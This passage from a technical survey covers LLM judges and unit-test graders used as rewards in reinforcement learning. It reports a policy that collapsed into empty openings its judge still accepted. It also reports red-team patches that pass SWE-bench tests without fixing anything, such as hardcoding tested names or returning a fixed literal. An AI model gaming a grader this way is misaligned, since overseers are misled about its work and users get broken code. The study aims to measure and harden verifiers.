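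Li and colleagues' VerifyBench covers university-level and competition problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. It has 3,989 questions, each with one response from QwQ-32B. Two annotators labelled every response and a third person reviewed the labels. About 45% of the responses were labelled correct. The judges received either the boxed answer or the whole response, with an output limit of either 8 or 4,000 tokens.

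With the whole response and the longer limit, the most accurate judge was a general-purpose model, Qwen3-14B, at 91.1%. The larger Qwen3-32B reached only 84.7%. The trained xVerify-8B reached 90.1%, but it accepted only 55.8% of the correct answers in mathematics, compared with 96.5% in chemistry.

### Do judges err by accepting?

Researchers often describe rules as too strict and judges as too lenient. The best-known evidence that judges are too lenient comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Gupta and Joshi report that the judge in that study accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. The study's rule checker had lower rates of both errors.

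Liu and colleagues also suspected that judges accept too many answers, because most of the disputed answers turned out to be wrong, and when two verdicts on a wrong answer conflict, the one that accepted it is the mistake. But the disputed answers are weak evidence of how often judges accept wrong answers overall. On the finished benchmark, most of the judges in the table above rejected correct answers at a higher rate than they accepted wrong ones.

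The table below adds results from other tests. The false-positive rates for Li and colleagues' benchmark are estimates calculated from accuracy, recall and the share of correct answers. General-Verifier is a small model trained to judge answers, and it generates reasoning before its verdict.

| Checker | Test | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
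| Cai and colleagues' judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| General-Verifier | VerifyBench (Li) | 32% | 7% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | VerifyBench (Li) | 11% | 6% | 0.83 |
| xVerify-8B | VerifyBench (Li) | 6% | 15% | 0.79 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Calibration sets | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

AceMath-7B-RM, whose error rates Gupta and Joshi take from *Noise-corrected GRPO*, is the clearest counterexample. This reward model scores mathematics solutions without a reference answer, so it does a different job from the other checkers in the table. Its false-positive rate may also be lower than it would be on a policy's own mistakes, because the wrong answers in the calibration sets were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot.

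The J values can't be used to rank the judges because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Some judges over-accept, but xVerify-8B leans towards rejecting on both benchmarks, and so does GPT-4.1 on VerifierBench. Developers would have to measure whether their judge over-accepts or over-rejects with the prompt and kind of answer they intend to use.

A false-positive rate measured on ordinary wrong answers can leave out the checker errors that matter most in training. It covers the mistakes models make when trying to solve the problem, but a policy in training may start producing outputs that aren't attempts to solve it.

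### Accepting answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues found this problem when one of their training runs failed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B to judge its answers against reference answers. They used REINFORCE, an older algorithm than GRPO that also makes highly rewarded answers more likely, and sampled four answers per question. The average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during training.

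Afterwards, the researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94.26% of cases it wrote only the same two-word phrase, which introduced reasoning that never followed. Nearly all the other outputs were similar empty openings. The judge still marked about 90% of these outputs as correct. The training reward was therefore high even though the true reward had collapsed. A small penalty for moving away from the original model had not prevented this collapse.

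To test whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues used ten inputs that contained no answer. Some were blank or a single punctuation mark, and the others were short phrases that typically introduce a solution. The researchers paired each input with questions and reference answers from five datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general science. Every acceptance was a false positive, so nobody had to label the responses.

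| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one input on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Tencent's 7B judge (trained) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

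These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on questions from many subjects but 28.2% on competition mathematics, while o1 accepted more of them on school arithmetic (17.6%) than on competition problems (0.4%).

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human labels almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 compared with 0.90. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Huang and colleagues likewise found judges that were more accurate than rules in static tests but easy for a model in training to exploit (*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*).

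### Why a larger judge is not safer

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest empty answers, but its kappa with human labels was only 0.10, so it was useless as a judge. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models, when used as judges, tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution. When the two match, the judge outputs YES without properly considering the policy's response. The researchers occasionally saw Claude 4 do this.

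If that explanation is right, removing the question from the prompt should help, and it did. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the MATH dataset. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, which suggests that solving the problem is not the whole explanation. Without the question, however, the judge can't detect that "12/36" is a bad answer to a question about simplifying fractions.

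Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably fix the problem. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. A single model can make the same mistake in every vote. Using different models may not help much either, since Gupta and Joshi cite a panel of nine leading judges whose errors overlapped so much that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

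Larger judges do seem to work better on ordinary answers. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize, a policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge did better than one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. But a developer who considers only accuracy could easily choose a judge that accepts empty answers.

### Training a judge on truncated solutions

Zhao and colleagues addressed the problem by training judges on examples of empty answers. They took 20,000 questions from the 160,000 examples used to train the Tencent judge and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task without solving it, and labelled it NO. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined 180,000 examples, after checking that these included none of the ten test inputs.

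The new 7-billion-parameter judge accepted an average of 0.1% of the empty answers, and at most 2.9% for any one input on any dataset. The 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8% on average and at most 5.4%. Neither judge became too strict in general. The smaller judge's kappa with human labels was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the Tencent judge.

The truncated solutions account for only part of this improvement. The Tencent judge started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and was trained on the original 160,000 examples alone, yet its average had already fallen to 1.1%, from 12.6% for the untrained model. Its different prompt may explain some of that drop, but ordinary training on verdicts seems to explain most of it. The truncated solutions mainly removed the remaining bad cases, such as the 11.5% in the table.

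All of these tests used fixed sets of answers. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired judge, so they did not show that it would have prevented the collapse. The repair targets one type of empty answer, and a policy that samples thousands of responses may find another type that the judge still accepts. In later work by other researchers, which Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 training runs against a model judge collapsed on mathematics problems.

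## Unit tests as graders

Unit tests check a program by running it, so differences in how an answer is written usually don't affect the grade. But the tests often reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training coding agents. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejects some correct solutions. On a set of 512 tasks that passed the audit, at least 26% of the solutions that the tests accepted were wrong.

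### How execution grading works

The checker first places the policy's program in an isolated environment, usually a container with limits on time and memory, so that an endless loop or a command that deletes files can't harm the training system. It then runs the tests, and a program $p$ earns the reward only if it passes all $n$ of them:

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \text{ passes every test } t_1, \dots, t_n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

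A program that passes 99 tests out of 100 therefore gets the same reward as one that doesn't start.

Larger software tasks mostly follow the design of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The policy receives a copy of the project's code and an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a change. It has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The tests come from the pull request that the project's developers used to resolve the issue, and the policy doesn't see them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests, and the patch has to pass both. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should continue to pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

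Most collections include a task only if the developers' own patch, the reference fix, passes the tests and the original code fails them. Zhang and colleagues point out that this shows only that the reward is attainable. Other correct fixes may still fail, and wrong ones may still pass. The environment also needs checking. Zhang and colleagues removed tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results, and they cut off each project's version history at the start of the task so that an agent could not look up the fix in the later history.

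### Why passing is not enough

If every test requires only what the task requires, a correct program will pass them all. A wrong program may pass them too, because the tests cover a finite number of inputs.

Suppose that a program gives the wrong output on a share $q$ of all possible inputs and that the tests are independent random draws from those inputs. The chance that the program passes $n$ tests is

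$$(1 - q)^n$$

A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has an 86% chance of passing 3 tests, but only about a 0.5% chance of passing 105. A program that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs still has a 90% chance of passing all 105.

Developers don't pick tests at random, so their tests can be worse or better than random ones at exposing faults. They tend to test similar, typical inputs, so the hundredth test may catch almost no faults that the first missed. The faulty maximum program from the first section, which returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, will pass a thousand tests if every list contains a positive number. But a developer who thinks to test a list of only negative numbers can expose the fault with one test. Random lists of ten numbers, with each number equally likely to be positive or negative, would expose it only about once in a thousand tries.

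The programs aren't random either. Training makes a policy more likely to write the kinds of programs that passed, which may include ones that recognize the test inputs and return the stored answers. Such a program passes every time, but it could be wrong on every other input, in which case its chance of passing under the formula would be practically zero.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes EvalPlus, a framework that generates extra tests for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. A language model writes some of the new test inputs, and EvalPlus creates others by altering existing inputs. The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, rejected a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. A reduced version with 47 times fewer tests was about as effective, so most of the added tests were redundant.

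Adding tests to a suite is fairly safe for short functions, because the description usually determines the correct output for every valid input, and running a reference solution produces it. An issue in a software project specifies much less, so two correct patches can differ in function names, error messages and behaviour in cases the issue doesn't cover. This makes both kinds of error harder to measure.

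### Attacking a benchmark's tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers selected by hand as fair. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested 49 of them by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that pass the tests but behave differently from a proper fix.

In one issue, the web framework Django mishandled memoryview, a Python object for binary data. The attacker's patch returned the literal text "memoryview" for every such object, whatever data it held, and passed the tests. An issue in the astronomy library Astropy was a request for properties to inherit their documentation. One patch handled only a property called "bar", the name used in the test, and set its documentation to the text the test checked for.

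The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that 28.5% of the tasks accepted such a patch, and papers that quote this figure are using that version. Rajan later ran the passing patches against the reference fixes and discovered that on three of the 14 tasks, the only "attacks" that passed were the reference fix itself. The November 2026 version therefore gives 22.4%. Even this counts every patch that behaves differently from the reference on some input, and stricter definitions lower it further:

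| Passing patches that count | Tasks affected, of 49 |
|---|---|
| Any patch from the attacker (first version) | 28.5% |
| Behaves differently from the reference fix on some input | 22.4% |
| A human reader also considers it a hack | 16.3% |
| Behaves differently on an input stated in the issue | 8.2% |

A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised the rate from 22.4% to 57.8%, but its prompt included 30 lines of the reference fix, which an ordinary policy would not see. Without those lines, the rate was 32.0%. Nobody read this attacker's patches to check which were actually wrong, and the 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so neither figure is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

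An attack rate measures how many tasks a model can cheat on when it is trying to, so it is also a poor guide to how often a policy will be rewarded for a wrong patch in practice. The 134 submitted models did better on the vulnerable tasks, which Rajan first took as evidence that weak tests were inflating their scores. In the later version, a gap of that size was indistinguishable from what randomly chosen tasks would show. The gap was larger on the stronger attacker's list of vulnerable tasks, but most of that gap arose because those tasks were easier to pass in general.

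### Different from the reference, or wrong?

A better measure for training is the share of rewarded patches that are wrong. Rajan examined 873 rewarded attempts from SWE-smith, a public collection of training data for coding agents. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the issue describes. Models that reviewed the differences judged only 6.9% of the patches to be wrong.

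The two figures are so far apart because a reference fix does more than the issue asks for. One issue that Zhang and colleagues discuss asks pandas, a data-analysis library, to warn users that it will stop supporting a certain kind of input, but gives no wording for the warning. Two patches with different warnings will produce different output on exactly the case that the issue describes, and both are correct. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, express the general relationship with sets of behaviours:

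$$B(\text{tests}) \subseteq B(\text{task}) \subseteq B(\text{reference fix})$$

The tests check part of what the task requires, while the reference fix does everything the task requires and some things it doesn't. If a wrong patch passes, it violates a requirement the tests don't check. A patch that differs from the reference fix only in behavior the task doesn't require is a legitimate alternative.

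Sometimes a difference from the reference fix does reveal a mistake. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe an issue in which SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. One coding tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. It removed the false error and passed the tests, but SymPy now accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The reference fix corrected the check instead.

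Wang and colleagues used PatchDiff to check patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The program prompts a language model to write tests on which a patch and the reference fix give different results. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches, which three coding tools had produced. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and were certain that 28.6% were wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches are wrong.

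Existing tests could have caught some of the wrong patches. To save time, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's existing tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

Other audits have produced very different numbers. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed. Yao and colleagues had an agent study each passing patch separately and write tests for requirements that the patch might violate. They counted a patch as wrong only if it failed a test that the reference fix passed and a second agent agreed that the task description required the tested behaviour.

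| Audit | Passing patches examined | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, three coding tools | about 11% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 11,041 patches | 19.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 805 patches | 7.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym, 1,854 patches | 26.1% |
| Rajan | SWE-smith, 873 patches | 6.9% |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSWE, 2,848 patches | 43.5% |
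| Rajan | DeepSWE 1.1, 1,344 patches | 0.9% |

The last two rows concern nearly the same benchmark, DeepSWE, whose tasks and tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests. Rajan started with 542 patches (40%) that behaved differently from the reference on a requirement in the instructions. Two models agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed 12 of those as wrong, found 20 harmless and was unsure about 15. The 40% is close to Yao and colleagues' 43.5%, which suggests the two audits disagree largely about which differences matter. But they also used different models' patches, and Rajan left out tasks with known faults, so the comparison can't settle which audit is right.

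Zhang and colleagues' figure of 26.1% is a conservative estimate. They counted a patch as a false positive only if two models labeled it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. Another 37.3% of the patches remained undecided. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the supposed false positives by hand, one agreed with 10 and the other with 12, so the 26.1% probably still includes some correct patches.

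None of the percentages in the table is a false-positive rate, because they are shares of the *accepted* patches. Yao and colleagues give enough information to convert theirs. Over all five benchmarks they studied, the tests accepted 4,487 attempts, of which the audit found 1,545 wrong, and rejected 4,375. If every rejected attempt was also wrong, the false-positive rate was

$$\frac{1{,}545}{1{,}545 + 4{,}375} \approx 26\%$$

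Some of the rejected attempts were probably correct, and leaving them out of the denominator would raise the rate. The rate would be lower if some of the audit's findings were mistaken.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Many unit tests check for things the task doesn't require, contrary to Yao and colleagues' assumption. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SWE-bench's tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. It asked experienced engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

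The review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests enforced implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for features that were not in the description in 18.8%.

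An example of the first fault comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue asks for diagrams that show type information. The developers happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. If a patch produces correct diagrams but has no function of that name, the test file crashes before any tests run.

The second fault often arises when developers fix several issues in one pull request. One pull request in SymPy resolved three issues with the same function, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

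The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model often failed them, and over-strict tests should be most common among such tasks. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may include others. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a sample of SWE-Gym. Among tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had an over-strict test that the researchers couldn't repair or chose not to, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved.

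A model can still pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original code. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One of them requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A test like this rewards memorization of the project's history and rejects a good fix from a model that has never seen that history.

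OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with human-written requirements. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Agents that could run the code then reviewed tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). A separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%).

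OpenAI counted tasks as broken if their tests were too strict, if their descriptions were incomplete or misleading, or if their tests covered too little and let unfinished work pass. The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests were too weak or because the models guessed or remembered what the descriptions left out.

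Zhang and colleagues tried to make such judgments less subjective. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examine every check in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model flagged a check as possibly rejecting a correct patch, agents wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the detail being checked, then ran the tests on it. They counted the check as faulty only if it rejected this patch. About half of the tasks that failed this audit had tests for behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Tests that required unspecified function names or other interfaces, exact wording, or arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth of the failed tasks.

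Running the alternative proves that the test rejects it, but a model still has to judge whether the alternative is a reasonable reading of the issue. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspicious details without knowing the models' verdicts, and agreed that the issue and the existing code left 33 of them open. Of 30 details that the models had not flagged, one researcher considered three open and the other considered one open.

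The 55% that Zhang and colleagues report is a share of tasks and does not directly measure the false-negative rate within them. The tests for one task may reject a single unusual fix and accept all the common ones. The tests for another may require a name that nobody could guess, so that the false-negative rate for that task is close to 100% and every rollout in the group gets a reward of 0.

Researchers can sometimes fix a task by changing its description instead of its test. In one task from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, a model failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added one sentence stating the missing requirement, it passed seven of eight. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all the later checks, which included checking that the new text didn't give away the solution.

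### What stronger tests can break

Adding tests to a suite reduces false positives but can increase false negatives, because a correct program has to pass every test. If each test independently has a 1% chance of requiring something wrong, a suite of 105 tests has a 65% chance of containing at least one such test.

Tests written by language models can be much worse than that. Rajan had a model write tests to block the attacks on SWE-bench Verified, then ran them on the reference fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference fixes failed 65 (61.9%). One test checked that Django's `escape` function decodes HTML, when it is meant to encode it. Others imported code incorrectly or passed the same argument twice. If a developer had added one of these tests to a training task, even the reference fix would have earned no reward.

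A model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. In the run that did not check new tests against the reference fix, the judge's verdicts implied that the tests had repaired seven of eight vulnerable tasks, but running them confirmed only one repair. Some of the tests failed on the reference fix. In other runs, a check removed such tests, but the judge still approved tests that both the reference fix and the attack could pass.

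Running each new test on the reference fix takes little compute and catches broken tests. It doesn't catch tests that require an incidental detail of the reference fix, because the reference passes them. Yu and colleagues designed SWE-ABS with this problem in mind. The system generates tests for the issue, asks a model to remove requirements specific to the reference fix, and adds tests for nearby lines of code that no test has reached. It then generates altered versions of the reference fix, and three models vote on whether each version is still correct. The system loosens tests that reject correct versions and writes new tests to catch incorrect versions that pass.

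The last stage, which used the altered fixes, contributed most of the improvement over ordinary generated tests. Those tests alone exposed at least one bad patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering more code raised this to 198, and the last stage raised it to 251. The top coding agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Even so, Yu and colleagues found by manual inspection that the new tests for 53 tasks (10.6%) still encoded details of the reference fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the final results. Leaving out the 53 tasks would have reduced the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683.

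Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the reference fix converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. Twenty-five patches skip this conversion. They work for ordinary passwords, but SWE-ABS rejects them because they fail when the password is a number. Yu and colleagues consider the missing conversion an error because the other program accepts only text. However, their summary of the issue describes the requested change as a different way of passing the password and doesn't mention numeric passwords.

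Yao and colleagues argue that writing tests from the task description, and using the reference fix only to check them, avoids this problem. They also tried a version that takes less work, in which they wrote tests for a few patches per task and ran them on all the others. These reused tests rejected 1,863 patches on three benchmarks, but the full audit, which studied each patch separately, had rejected only 49.2% of those. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. Reusing tests is closer to what training requires, since a training checker has to apply a fixed set of tests to new patches.

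Zhang and colleagues used a stricter filter when they added tests to their 512 tasks. They kept a new test only if it accepted the reference fix and every other passing patch that they had not identified as wrong. A reviewing agent checked 30 of the resulting rejections and agreed with all of them. But the stricter filter reduced coverage. The 493 remaining tests rejected 264 of the 484 known false positives, and 81 tasks with false positives got no new tests, mostly because the researchers had no acceptable patch besides the reference to try them on.

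Careful human repair doesn't remove every flaw either. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours on problems that automated audits had flagged in SWE-Bench Pro. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, then had the repaired tasks solved again from the description alone to make sure they were fair. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the tasks, so very few can still have tests that reject every reasonable fix.

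A high pass rate can't show that the tests reject wrong fixes, though. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the repaired tasks, and in 23 of them the tests accepted a patch that a model judged to be a hack. One patch replaced a program for rewriting search queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that was supposed to block untrusted arguments but blocked only the two that the tests tried. Rajan wrote a new test for each of the 23 tasks to counter the attack. Each task's reference fix passes its new test, but other correct fixes might not.

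## Random errors and the strength of the learning signal

When a checker's errors are random, training still moves the policy towards correct answers as long as J is above zero. The errors weaken the learning signal, but two checkers with the same J can weaken it by very different amounts, depending on how hard the problems are. Real errors are often not random. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that test suites accept the same wrong programs every time they appear. The random case is simpler and has an exact solution.

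### The advantage gap

Rad and colleagues start with a single problem and divide the policy's answers to it into correct and wrong ones. Let $w$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $f$ the checker's false-positive rate and $n$ its false-negative rate. Correct answers earn $1-n$ on average and wrong answers earn $f$, so the mean reward is

$$m = (1-w)(1-n) + wf = (1-n) - Jw$$

Every reward is either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation follows from the mean:

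$$s = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

The average reward of a correct answer is $Jw$ above the mean, and that of a wrong answer is $J(1-w)$ below it. Dividing by $s$ gives the expected advantages:

$$E[A \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{Jw}{s}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{wrong}] = -\frac{J(1-w)}{s}$$

The gap between them is $J/s$. Since $s$ is positive, the gap has the same sign as J.

To get from the gap to a speed of learning, Rad and colleagues describe the policy by its log-odds of giving a wrong answer, $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$. An average update lowers the log-odds by $\eta\, w(1-w)\, J/s$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A small change in the log-odds changes $w$ itself by $w(1-w)$ times as much, so this factor appears twice:

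$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,[w(1-w)]^2$$

If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, any change in the share is due to chance. If J is negative, the share grows until wrong answers dominate. Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

The squared factor makes learning slow on very hard and very easy problems. With a perfect checker, $w$ falls 4.6 times as fast when half of the answers are wrong as when 90% are wrong, even though the gap is smaller (2 rather than 3.33).

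The derivation relies on several assumptions. The errors must be random and independent across answers. Each update must be small and use fresh answers from the current policy. The derivation also treats each problem separately, although in practice training on one problem changes the policy's answers to others. It uses the true mean and standard deviation of the rewards, which a group of eight rollouts can only estimate.

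### The same J at different costs

Suppose 90% of the answers to a hard problem are wrong. A perfect checker gives a mean reward of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the gap is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33. A checker that rejects 20% of the correct answers and makes no other errors has J = 0.8. The mean drops to 0.08, the standard deviation to 0.271 and the gap to 2.95. A checker that instead accepts 20% of the wrong answers also has J = 0.8, but the mean rises to 0.28 and the standard deviation to 0.449, so the gap drops to 1.78.

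| Checker | J | 90% of answers wrong | 50% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 20% false negatives | 0.8 | 2.95 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| 20% false positives | 0.8 | 1.78 | 1.63 | 2.95 |

Of 100 answers to the hard problem, 10 deserve a reward. False negatives remove 2 of these rewards, while false positives add 18 undeserved ones. The two gaps swap on the easy problem because 90 answers deserve a reward, so false negatives remove 18 rewards and false positives add only 2.

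The differences are smaller with realistic group sizes. Averaging over all possible outcomes for a group of eight gives gaps of 2.33, 1.91 and 1.59 on the hard problem, in the same order as in the table. The differences shrink partly because many groups contain only wrong answers, and a perfect checker gives such groups no signal. In implementations that don't divide by the standard deviation, the expected gap is J, which is 0.8 for either kind of error.

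Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. This estimate holds when half the answers are wrong and the two error rates are equal, but not in general. In the example, 20% false positives on a hard problem almost halve the gap even though J is still 0.8.

As the policy improves, hard problems become easy and false negatives do more harm than false positives. Near the end of training, almost all answers are correct, but a checker with false negatives still rejects some of them at random. The standard deviation therefore stays above zero and the gap stops growing. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the training time. Without false negatives, it falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, even if the checker has false positives.

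### Testing the sign of J on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as the truth and flipped them at random, with separate rates for correct and wrong programs. They trained for 1,410 steps using GRPO with groups of eight. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that the policy solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

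| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The results change direction at J = 0, as the theory predicts. But the fall at J = −0.1 is surprisingly steep, because the theory predicts slow unlearning when J is just below zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer responses, which hit the length limit and get a reward of 0 even if their reasoning was correct up to that point. These extra false negatives would lower J further.

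At J = 0.3, false positives harmed training more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues relate this to their result about the end of training, but that result implies the opposite, because the rate is faster for a checker without false negatives. The hard-problem calculation explains the finding better. If every problem were as hard as the average one was at the start, the gap would be 1.56 with 70% false negatives and 0.68 with 70% false positives. Even the best policy solved only about a fifth of the validation problems, so most of the training was probably on hard problems. The finding may therefore not hold for a policy that already solves most of its training problems.

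### Flipping a whole group

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* examines a different kind of random error, in which all the verdicts in a group flip together. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, and each group had 16 rollouts. Each time a problem came up, the researchers decided at random, with a given probability, whether to reverse every test result in its group. The table shows the average score at two fixed points late in training, measured with the true tests on 90 validation problems. The untrained model scored 0.487.

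| Groups flipped | Late score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Every setting up to 20% came within one point of clean training, but the interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs (three to six per setting), not the uncertainty from having just 90 validation problems.

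Flips that affected answers individually did more harm. The next table compares the best scores during training when the researchers flipped 10% of the results in four ways. Most settings had only one or two runs.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
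| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Whole-group flips do less damage because of the way GRPO calculates advantages. Flipping a group turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$. The mean $m$ becomes $1-m$ and the standard deviation stays the same, so each advantage $A$ becomes exactly $-A$. If a share $e$ of groups flips, the expected advantage is

$$(1-e)A + e(-A) = (1-2e)A$$

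With 10% of the groups flipped, training keeps 80% of the expected signal and its direction is unchanged.

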